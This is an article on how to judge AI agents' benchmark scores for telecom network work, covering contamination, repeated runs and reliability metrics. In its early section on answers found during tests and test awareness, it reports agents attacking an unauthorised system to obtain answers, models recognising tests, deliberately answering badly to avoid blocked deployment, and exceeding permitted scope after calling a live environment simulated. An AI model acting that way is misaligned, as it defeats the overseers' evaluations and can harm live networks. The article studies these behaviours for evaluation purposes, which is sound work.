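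A model trained on telecom standards should do better on telecom questions, just as a trained engineer would, so leading the table does not show contamination. But because several of the benchmarks draw on the same standards, the lead also does not show how far the extra skill extends to other documents or to real faults.

An experiment could settle much of the question of whether a telecom model's benchmark gain reflects real skill. Engineers who have seen neither the benchmark nor the training questions would write a new test in another format, such as open questions about faults from their own networks. Both the telecom model and the general model it started from would take the public benchmark and the new test. Suppose telecom training raised the public benchmark score from 75% to 90%. If it also raised the new test score from 60% to 74%, most of the gain would be real skill. A rise from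 60% to 62% would suggest that the model had mainly learned the benchmark's sources or format. To find out which, the engineers could write one set of questions about the old documents in a new format and another about new documents in the old format.

### Answers found during the test

Testers can prevent an agent from looking up some answers by cutting off its internet access and keeping answer keys off the test machine. If a test has to allow searches, they can read the logs to see what the agent opened. Comparing scores with and without web access is less informative, because a drop could come from losing either the answer key or legitimate reference material.

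OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym Honeypot to see whether agents would go after answers that were out of bounds. The agent must break into one authorised target. A second system nearby, which the agent has no permission to attack, contains confidential test files and a way to steal the answer. In what appears to be the same test, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

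The agent in this test faces difficult or impossible tasks, so 48% is not an estimate of how often it would look for an answer key in an ordinary benchmark. The zero for Astra is also hard to interpret. Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible, so it may have left the second system alone partly because it suspected it was being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

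Developers now report such suspicions in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, describes the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the attempts in which a model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test, in each of two sets of tests. For the first, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. In the second, the research organisation Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage.

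| Setting | Model | Attempts with awareness of a test in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The rate in the original Codex work was 0.76%, though that work came from several different models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested. That seems a sensible precaution when designing tests, but a rise in the rate doesn't show that awareness will become universal.

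OpenAI suggests treating a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about grading or monitoring during it. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well that may be absent at work, just as a contaminated model has answers that it would lack there. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model can earn training rewards for good behaviour either by caring about the user's interests or by working out what the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave alike in training, but may behave differently when the second concludes that nobody is checking.

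OpenAI's o3 went through a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Over that stage, the share of attempts in which it mentioned a test of its conduct rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of its conduct, but stayed at zero on tests of its engineering ability. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight rose on both.

This difference matters to the operator because recognising a quiz about neighbour lists usually doesn't help a model, which should give the correct answer anyway. But recognising a test of whether it asks permission before changing a live cell could change the result. Ability scores can also be affected. In one of OpenAI's experiments, models learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as blocking their own deployment. The final version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of attempts, in some cases by deliberately answering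 badly. Few technical benchmarks attach such consequences to a high score.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always explain a good result. In the Codex simulation, flags for serious misbehaviour fell 53%, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from awareness that the models expressed. Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way, because Astra mentioned being tested so often and the testing period lasted only three days.

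All these figures depend on what models write down. On one test that tempted o3 to falsify logs, later training cut reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model now had better motives or had stopped writing such thoughts down. Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't solve the problem because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question signals a test.

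The opposite mistake, taking a live network for a simulation, could be more dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra for OpenAI's system card, notes that in earlier security incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking actions outside their permitted scope. A model managing a network might likewise restart a busy cell without asking.

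The operator could make its own test harder to recognise by replaying old fault tickets, as OpenAI did with Codex tasks. To check how realistic its simulations were, OpenAI gave a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A simulated network with three cells and no other traffic would probably be much easier to tell from a real one.

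## Experiments that repeat and vary the same task

A benchmark score usually comes from one attempt at each item. If the hypothetical operator's model attempts the same repair five times from the same starting point, it may succeed four times and fail once, so a single attempt could have produced either result. Testers can repeat each item to see how much the score depends on chance. They can also change the wording, the data format or the behaviour of the tools to see how much it depends on details that shouldn't matter.

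### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task that a tester runs n times with c successes, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

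pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. If a model succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Every pair includes at least one success, so pass@2 is 1, but only six pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the pass rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is too high on average because it lets the same run count twice.

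A benchmark's overall figure is the average of these results across its tasks. Suppose Model A and Model B now both average 80%, but A solves the same 80% of tasks every time, while B solves each task with a probability of 0.8. Applying the formulas to the average pass rate instead would hide this difference.

| | Average pass rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
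| Model B | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 1.00 | 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 |

A is usually easier to deploy safely, because the operator can test it to find which faults it fails to repair and then keep it away from them. This works only if those faults share something an engineer can recognise beforehand. Otherwise, A loses much of its advantage. B can fail today on a repair it completed yesterday, so no amount of testing clears it for any particular kind of fault.

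B's near-perfect pass@4 helps only if failed attempts do little harm and someone can identify the successful one. For diagnoses, the majority of five independent attempts would be right about 94% of the time. Voting doesn't work for live changes, because the first wrong change has already reached the network. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that people often treat pass@k as an upper bound on success over repeated attempts, and that pass^k can serve as a lower bound on consistent performance. The lower bound is more relevant for an agent that works unattended on a live network.

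Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a test of 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 52% of the tasks in all five runs and about 60% on the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts a task as solved after one success in five runs, as pass@5 does, only about 8% of the tasks had mixed results, and GPT-5.5 behaved much more like A than like B. Toloka is a data vendor and ran the test itself, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

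### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Repetition makes a score more precise only up to a point. For M independently chosen tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu divide the squared standard error into two parts:

SE² = v / M + q / (N × M)

The first part comes from v, the variance between tasks in the model's true chance of success. The second comes from q, the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second part. With 100 tasks and ten runs each, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for B but 4 points for A, the same as A would have after one run of each task. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points. The operator should therefore be wary of a vendor who advertises 1,000 test runs without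 saying how many different faults they covered.

Repeated runs are better at showing what changed between two versions of a model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training, on about 500 simulated business tasks. In banking support, the average pass rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of those falls will be noise. Across all the tasks, pass@20 was almost the same before and after, which suggests that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes do. An operator that installs an improved model should still rerun its own most important repairs, since the model could have become worse at them.

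### Fifteen models, five runs and three kinds of disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues both repeated and varied tasks in one experiment. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults and 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps.

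Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Results can still vary at zero because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. The team then introduced three kinds of disturbance:

- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of a hurried user.
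- **Faults:** The harness disrupted 20% of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar failures.
- **Formats:** The tools presented the same information differently. For example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The following table lists the twelve metrics, with ranges from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* that combine both benchmarks. The best possible score on every metric is 1.

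| Part of reliability | Metric | Calculation | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each kind of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
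| Consistency | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Formats | The same ratio for changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio for reworded requests | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
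| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity where the agent broke a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

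The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average can hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency is 1 if all runs of a task have the same result and 0 if they split evenly. Model A would score 1. Model B would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs but about 0.49 over five, because five runs sometimes have the same result by chance. A score of 0.6 from five runs is therefore closer to what random failure would produce than it seems.

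### What improved and what did not

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. The best calibration score in Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* is 0.97, which means that confidence and success differed by an average of 3 percentage points. Newer models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The finding on rule violations depends on GPT-4o as the judge, and the team leaves human checks to future work.

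Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The most accurate agent answered 79.2% of the questions correctly but had a discrimination score of 0.57, where chance would give 0.5. An agent that answered only 25.7% correctly scored 0.76. One possible reason is that a strong agent's remaining mistakes are the subtle ones, which are hard for the agent itself to notice.

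Good calibration is not much help to the operator without discrimination. A model that reports 80% confidence for every fault and repairs 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an engineer choose which repairs to check. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents would become more accurate if they skipped the cases they were least sure of. For most models this worked no better than skipping cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

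Consistency also improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but varied their order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Consistency can also depend heavily on the task. In Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA, the second-lowest of the 15 agents there.

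Older consistency figures from this project need care because the original formula mistakenly gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same result. The average of 0.52 for the airline tasks comes from that formula, so it is the share of tasks with five identical results, and the old figures are still useful when read this way. In Princeton's older airline table, one agent averaged 83.1% and had identical results on 20 of the 26 tasks, while another averaged 78.5% and had identical results on 13. If the averages come from the same five runs, the first agent must have passed at least 17 tasks every time, and the second at most 13. In that case, the agents differ by at least 15 points on pass^5, although their average accuracy differs by less than 5.

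Operators can check for this kind of instability without answer keys. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared which tools six models called, in what order and with what arguments, across 1,140 runs on 19 tasks. A telecom operator could make the same comparison using old fault tickets that nobody has labelled with correct answers. This would expose a model whose actions vary between runs, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

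Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but the fault test was milder than "20%" suggests. In the published pseudocode, the harness itself retries a disrupted call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would then see a failure on only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

of its calls. Scores near 1 are therefore weak evidence that an agent could work through a serious outage, when several network tools might stop responding together.

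Wording made more difference. On GAIA, the worst-affected agent kept only 66% of its normal accuracy when users phrased their requests casually. Some of this drop may have come from changes in meaning, since the paper doesn't describe anyone checking that the rewrites preserved it. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewrite of it names Paris, which makes the question easier. Other rewrites may have lost a detail and made a question harder or impossible to answer. The airline agents' performance dropped less, possibly because their tools allow only a few valid actions however the customer phrases the request.

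### How far the conclusion holds

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics and equal weights is subjective and encourage users to choose their own. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the work, that they chose the metrics before running the experiments so that a belief in slow progress could not influence the choice.

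This reply doesn't address how the overall score compresses differences. Robustness is already near its maximum for most agents, and an agent that fails almost every task can be very consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the highest reliability score is 0.87. Almost any progress would look small in such a narrow range, so the separate metrics are better evidence than the total.

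The experiment also used only two benchmarks, with one agent program on each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that other programs could give quite different results. They plan to test more advanced ones, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The temperature of zero may also have made the models look better than they should, because some agents need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. For a telecom operator, the most serious gap is probably that the experiment included no network equipment.

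A more basic objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. In the blog post, they put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that language model agents are on track to reach it.

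The tracker's corrected figures partly support the objection. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, while the other eleven range from 0.55 to 0.80. The most capable agents do seem to be more consistent, though high accuracy alone accounts for part of this. Discrimination on GAIA is better evidence for treating reliability separately from capability, since the most accurate agent has the lowest discrimination score.

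None of this covers the strongest current models. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed 15 agents, none with a model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and there were no results for GPT-6 Astra. The latest update closed several routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file containing the correct answer in a folder the agent could open and a set of public copies on the web.

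### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, scored individual tool calls rather than whole tasks. This shows which step went wrong. They distinguished calling the wrong tool from calling the right tool with a wrong argument. For example, if an operator asks a model to raise the power of cell 17, calling `add_neighbour` would be the first kind of error. Calling `set_power(cell=17, dbm=20)` would be the second if the cell's power were already 20 dBm or higher.

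In August 2026, the researchers tested models on artificial chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool returned a number, and the model had to use a rule about even and odd numbers to decide which tool to pass it to next. The researchers tested each model both with a correct history supplied before every call and with the history of its own earlier calls, including any mistakes. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right with a correct history but 18% with its own.

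Not every model collapsed like this, as Qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 calls and gpt-oss-120b made one. Most of the evidence comes from two small models, and one of them, allam-2-7b, tended to do the opposite of what the rule required. The study also can't show which kind of error is more common in real work. In all 389 first errors, the model chose the wrong tool, but it only had to copy the arguments from the previous result. A model has far more opportunity to get an argument wrong when it has to work out the value, such as by converting 20 watts to 43 dBm.

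The study's more general finding is that much of the apparent collapse in accuracy after a mistake came from the grading. Once a model had made a wrong call, it had a number that was not in the stored answer and no way to work out the right one, so every later call was graded as wrong. None of 580 chances to return to the stored path succeeded. Noorain and colleagues regraded the same outputs, giving credit for any call that correctly continued from the number the model actually had. With this grading, accuracy after a mistake was about 15% lower than before it for Llama and 32% lower for allam-2-7b, both with wide margins of error.

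The operator needs both kinds of result. A model that looks up the wrong cell and then follows the correct procedure for that cell has shown some skill, but it has still changed the wrong cell.

### How errors add up over a task

Suppose that a repair takes ten calls, each call is right 94% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong call ruins the repair. The chance of success is

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

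so a model that is wrong on about one call in 17 would fail almost half its repairs. To complete nine repairs in ten, it would need to get about 99% of its calls right.

The 54% figure depends heavily on the assumption that calls fail independently. A hundred such repairs contain 1,000 calls, 60 of them wrong. Only 40 repairs succeed if each wrong call falls in a different repair, but 94 succeed if the wrong calls all fall in the same six. Real errors probably cluster somewhat, because some faults are harder than others and one mistake can lead to the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, and 33% and 48% on two other agent benchmarks, resemble cases in which earlier errors led to later ones. The estimate comes from reading annotated failures by hand, and the paper says that judging single steps is subjective.

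If errors cluster, more repairs will contain none at the same average error rate, so 54% would be too low. But the repairs that fail may contain several harmful changes instead of one.

The estimate would be too high if the 94% came from tests of single calls. Llama's accuracy fell from 70% on single calls to 54% in chains of eight, even with a correct history. If the operator's model started at 94% and lost one percentage point with each call, it would complete only about 33% of its ten-call repairs.

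If the model noticed and fixed half its wrong calls in time, the operator's 54% chance of success would rise to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. *ReflectPO* (2026) found much less recovery in a small model, Qwen3-8B, which corrected 19% of its faulty steps on τ²-bench and the Berkeley leaderboard's conversations. At that rate, the chance of success would rise to about 61%.

Even these calculations assume that an uncorrected error is always fatal and a corrected one is harmless. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovery may not have caused the whole difference, since errors are probably easier to fix on easier tasks. But the 20.6% completed without any recovery shows that some errors do not affect the final result.

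Failed runs often contain a missed chance to recover. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The first fault typically appeared in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes runs in which an agent noticed the problem and recovered.

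Recovery is also less useful when actions have lasting effects. Switching a cell back on, for example, does not reconnect the calls it was carrying. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

### Knowing when not to answer

A model can avoid some errors by declining to answer, but ordinary scoring doesn't reward this. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers the remaining 40 incorrectly, while the second answers 10 incorrectly and says "I don't know" to 30. Both score 60%. The guessing rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect and declined answers. It is 100% for the first model and 25% for the second.

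OpenAI has argued that models keep making things up partly because tests reward guessing. One remedy is to subtract w points for each wrong answer. A model then gains from guessing only if its chance of being right is above

w / (1 + w)

Any guess is worthwhile if wrong answers carry no penalty, but with a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Models can differ in how often they guess even without such a penalty. In September 2025, Princeton researchers found that on AssistantBench, a test of web searching, GPT-5 guessed less often than OpenAI's older o3, and its answers were more often correct.

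When the model declines a repair, the operator has to pass the fault to an engineer. If that takes the engineer 15 minutes and a wrong change takes 25 hours to fix, the model should act alone only when it has at least a 99% chance of success. A model that is 90% sure of every repair, and right 90% of the time, should then decline them all. The model would also have to judge its chances before making the change. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished, when a wrong setting would already be live.

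## Comparisons between benchmarks within one field

Repeated runs show how consistently a model handles one benchmark's tasks. To learn how far that result extends, the hypothetical operator can compare the model's scores on several telecom benchmarks. If the benchmarks all measured one general skill at telecom work, models would rank in much the same order on each, which researchers call convergent validity. Telecom benchmarks agree only in part, and a model that leads on one task can come last on another.

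### The GSMA's five benchmarks

GSMA (2025) published results on five benchmarks in October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average, 65.6, but its scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 27.1 to 82.5. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* has January 2026 scores for nine models on four of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.2, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | Items in January |
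|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | Answers multiple-choice questions about telecom | 82.5 | 83.6 | 84.6 | 1,000 |
| TeleLogs | Picks the cause of a 5G fault, typically from eight options | 80.0 | 75 | 57 | 100 |
| TeleMath | Calculates a numerical answer | 70.3 | 39 | 35 | 100 |
| 3GPP-TSG | Matches a technical text to the 3GPP group responsible for it | 67.9 | 54 | 63 | 100 |
| TeleYAML | Writes a network configuration from a plain-language request | 27.1 | no score | no score | none |

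None of these scores covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

TeleYAML is the closest of the five to what the operator has in mind. Powell reports that the top models all scored under 30 and calls this an automation bottleneck. GPT-5's 27.1 is based on quality grades, not a pass rate. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each configuration with a reference solution and graded it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness, fit with the request and quality of reasoning. GSMA doesn't explain how it converted those grades into scores out of 100. If it multiplied them by ten, GPT-5's average grade was 2.7 and the worst possible score was 10. The operator would want to know what share of the configurations would have worked, which the published score doesn't measure.

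Most models scored between 25 and 30 on TeleYAML, a very narrow range for models that differ so much on other benchmarks. GSMA attributes this to the task's dependence on rigid format rules, which larger models have learned no better than smaller ones. If so, giving a model the right documentation might raise its score a lot. It's also possible that the judge gives nearly every imperfect file a similar low grade. Engineers could check this by loading a sample of the files into a test network.

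The table can't be read as a trend. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored 31 points lower on TeleMath and 14 points lower on 3GPP-TSG. The 31-point drop is far too large to be chance, even with 100 items, and GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be that much worse at mathematics. More likely, something about the test changed, such as the items, the instructions or the amount of reasoning allowed.

Chance does matter for smaller gaps. On TeleLogs, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 18 points, and the standard error of the difference is

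√(4.35² + 4.98²) ≈ 6.6 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 31 points, so GPT-5.2 is probably better at this task. On 3GPP-TSG, Claude Opus 4.5 leads by 9 points, but the interval runs from a 5-point deficit to a 23-point lead. On this evidence, the operator could reasonably prefer GPT-5.2 for diagnosing faults but should not choose Claude Opus 4.5 for its knowledge of 3GPP documents. TeleQnA has ten times as many items but doesn't separate the two models either, because their scores are only one point apart.

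A small specialised model can also beat a much larger general one on a single task. In October 2025, AT&T's adapted version of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), had the highest TeleLogs score. TeleLogs includes more than 2,000 training questions as well as its 800 test questions, so training on similar questions may explain part of that lead.

In Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers*, Powell says frontier models are not getting much better at interpreting 3GPP standards or diagnosing faults in radio networks. The public scores don't settle this. The one-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on TeleQnA fits the claim, but the larger drops on the other benchmarks suggest the two sets of results aren't comparable.

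The GSMA also has an interest in the outcome. It describes its mission as developing benchmarks, datasets and models together, and it supplied training data for OTel 2.0, the AT&T model that took first place. Some participants also helped develop the benchmarks their models compete on. According to Middle East AI News, a group co-led by Khalifa University's 6G Research Centre developed TeleYAML, and a model from the same university later topped the leaderboard. AT&T co-led the group responsible for TeleLogs. These ties don't make the scores wrong, and the GSMA's members are operators who would suffer from bad advice. But the operator should want the comparison repeated by someone with no model or dataset to promote, ideally with the best general models given access to the same telecom documents.

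### Customer support and network repair

Leading models now make almost no mistakes on the telecom part of τ²-bench. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% in November 2026, with GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. With 114 tasks, 99.1% is about one failure per run. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% on a telecom benchmark, even though its tasks involve only helping a customer fix a phone.

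TeleCom-Bench gives a very different picture. Xiao and colleagues tested eight models from 2025: two sizes of Qwen3 (32B and 235B), Kimi K2, Doubao-pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4.1. Their paper, from May 2026, reports these scores on the six steps of a network job:

| Step | Lowest score | Highest score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | 92.7% | 94.5% | Qwen3-235B |
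| Entity extraction | 81.3% | 99.7% | Six models tied |
| Event verification | 13.0% | 81.9% | Grok 4.1 |
| Tool invocation | 45.5% | 94.1% | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Root cause diagnosis | 26.6% | 71.5% | Qwen3-235B |
| Solution generation | 4.7% | 30.7% | Doubao-pro |

GLM-4.7 had the lowest score on diagnosis and got only 9.6% on repairs, although its smaller relative, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 98.8% on the customer-support benchmark τ²-bench. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but it suggests that a customer-support score shouldn't be treated as evidence of network engineering ability.

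Qwen3-235B had the lowest score on repairs, 4.7%, but would average about 68% across all items, largely because so many of them test intent recognition.

Scores on equipment knowledge varied in a similar way. Qwen3-32B led on wireless products with 73.0%, while Grok 4.1 led on wired products with 62.6% but scored only 52.6% on wireless ones. Operators could rightly choose different models depending on whether they need help with radio masts or fibre links.

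### Is there an "execution wall"?

Xiao and colleagues describe the fall in scores from diagnosis to repair as a universal "execution wall", which they define as a gap of more than 50 percentage points. Only two of the eight models, Qwen3-235B (67 points) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (57 points), meet that definition. The other six have gaps of 17 to 49 points. All eight models did score much lower on repair than on diagnosis, but calling this a universal "execution wall" overstates the results.

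What the pattern means depends on how often exact-match grading fails good repairs. Suppose the grader never passes a bad repair but fails a share a of the good ones. Then

true success rate = score / (1 − a)

If the grader failed half of Doubao-pro's good repairs, the model's true repair rate would be 30.7 / 0.5, or about 61%. That equals its diagnosis score, so there would be no gap. For Qwen3-235B, the grader would have to fail more than 93% of good repairs to close the gap. That seems high, but it could happen if the model consistently wrote its answers in a form the references don't use.

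The rankings give another reason for suspicion. Qwen3-235B is the best of the eight models at diagnosis and the worst at repairs, where the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored three times as high. DeepSeek-V3.2 came second on diagnosis and seventh on repairs. Knowledge of faults should help at least a little with fixing them. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a repair score that depended heavily on wording could produce these results. Experienced engineers could test this by reading 100 failed repairs from each of these models and marking the ones that would have worked.

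The paper's explanation for differences in tool calling is weaker still. It reports a correlation of 0.87 between tool-calling scores and a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model is active for each piece of text. It contrasts DeepSeek-V3.2 with the "dense" Qwen3-235B, but Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its full name is Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the suffix means that 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active at a time. It also has the lowest tool-calling score of the eight models.

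Xiao and colleagues add that even the best repair score is far below "the 95% threshold required for autonomous deployment". They give no source for this threshold, and a single threshold is unlikely to suit both changing an antenna's tilt and restarting the core network.

The test also differs from current practice in ways that could make its scores too high or too low. Each result is a majority vote over three attempts, which probably raises scores compared with a single attempt. But the models could not try a repair and check the result, which may lower scores, and newer models may do better. An operator can conclude from TeleCom-Bench that success at recognising requests and calling tools doesn't guarantee good repairs, but not that today's models fix fewer than a third of faults.

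### The same ability in different forms

Benchmarks disagree partly because they ask questions in different forms. *Net-Reason* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) asked the same telecom questions with and without multiple-choice options. The benchmark has 503 questions about tables in 36 technical documents, and the model sees the relevant table. Qwen2.5-14B Instruct scored 98.3% when it had four options to choose from and 59.9% when it had none.

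The second figure is an average grade between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge, so some of the gap may come from partial credit or harsh marking. Three experts who graded 48 answers by hand agreed only moderately with the judge, with a correlation of 0.51. Even so, the multiple-choice version is close to saturation. Most of the models with at least 4 billion parameters scored 94% or more on it, so it barely separates them. Their order was largely the same on both versions, so the easier one mainly hid how often they fail.

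Benchmarks with the same label can also cover different things. Diddee and colleagues built BenchBrowser, a search tool that lets people check what benchmarks cover for their own uses. A user describes a task in plain language, and a language model writes three sample questions for it. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and an LLM judge removes those that are clearly off topic.

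When BenchBrowser searched for items about writing a function in Python, the judge rated 87% of the results as relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. These percentages are rough because people who rated results from other searches often disagreed about relevance, but the gap between Python and Go is too wide for such disagreement to explain. A simpler keyword search showed the same trend.

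Diddee and colleagues also ranked eight models on established benchmarks and then on the items that BenchBrowser retrieved for the same purpose. For some purposes the ranking barely changed. For questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice test dropped almost to the bottom when they had to choose how a passage continues. The researchers found three common reasons for such reversals: the scoring rules may differ, the same label may cover different tasks, or one set may test knowledge of facts while the other tests the ability to apply them.

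All three apply to telecoms. TeleQnA mostly tests factual knowledge, TeleLogs tests the interpretation of measurements, and TeleYAML is scored by a judge's grade rather than by the number of correct answers, as the other two are. The operator could apply the method by collecting every public telecom item about missing neighbour entries, counting them, and checking the model's results on those alone. If there were only three, that would show how little the public benchmarks cover the problem.

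### Right answers on weak grounds in cloud operations

A model can also name the right cause of a fault without having established that it is the cause. Benchmarks for cloud operations give better evidence about this than telecom benchmarks do. In both fields, an engineer reads alerts and logs, traces a failure through connected systems and identifies what to change. Many of the cloud benchmarks use Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines.

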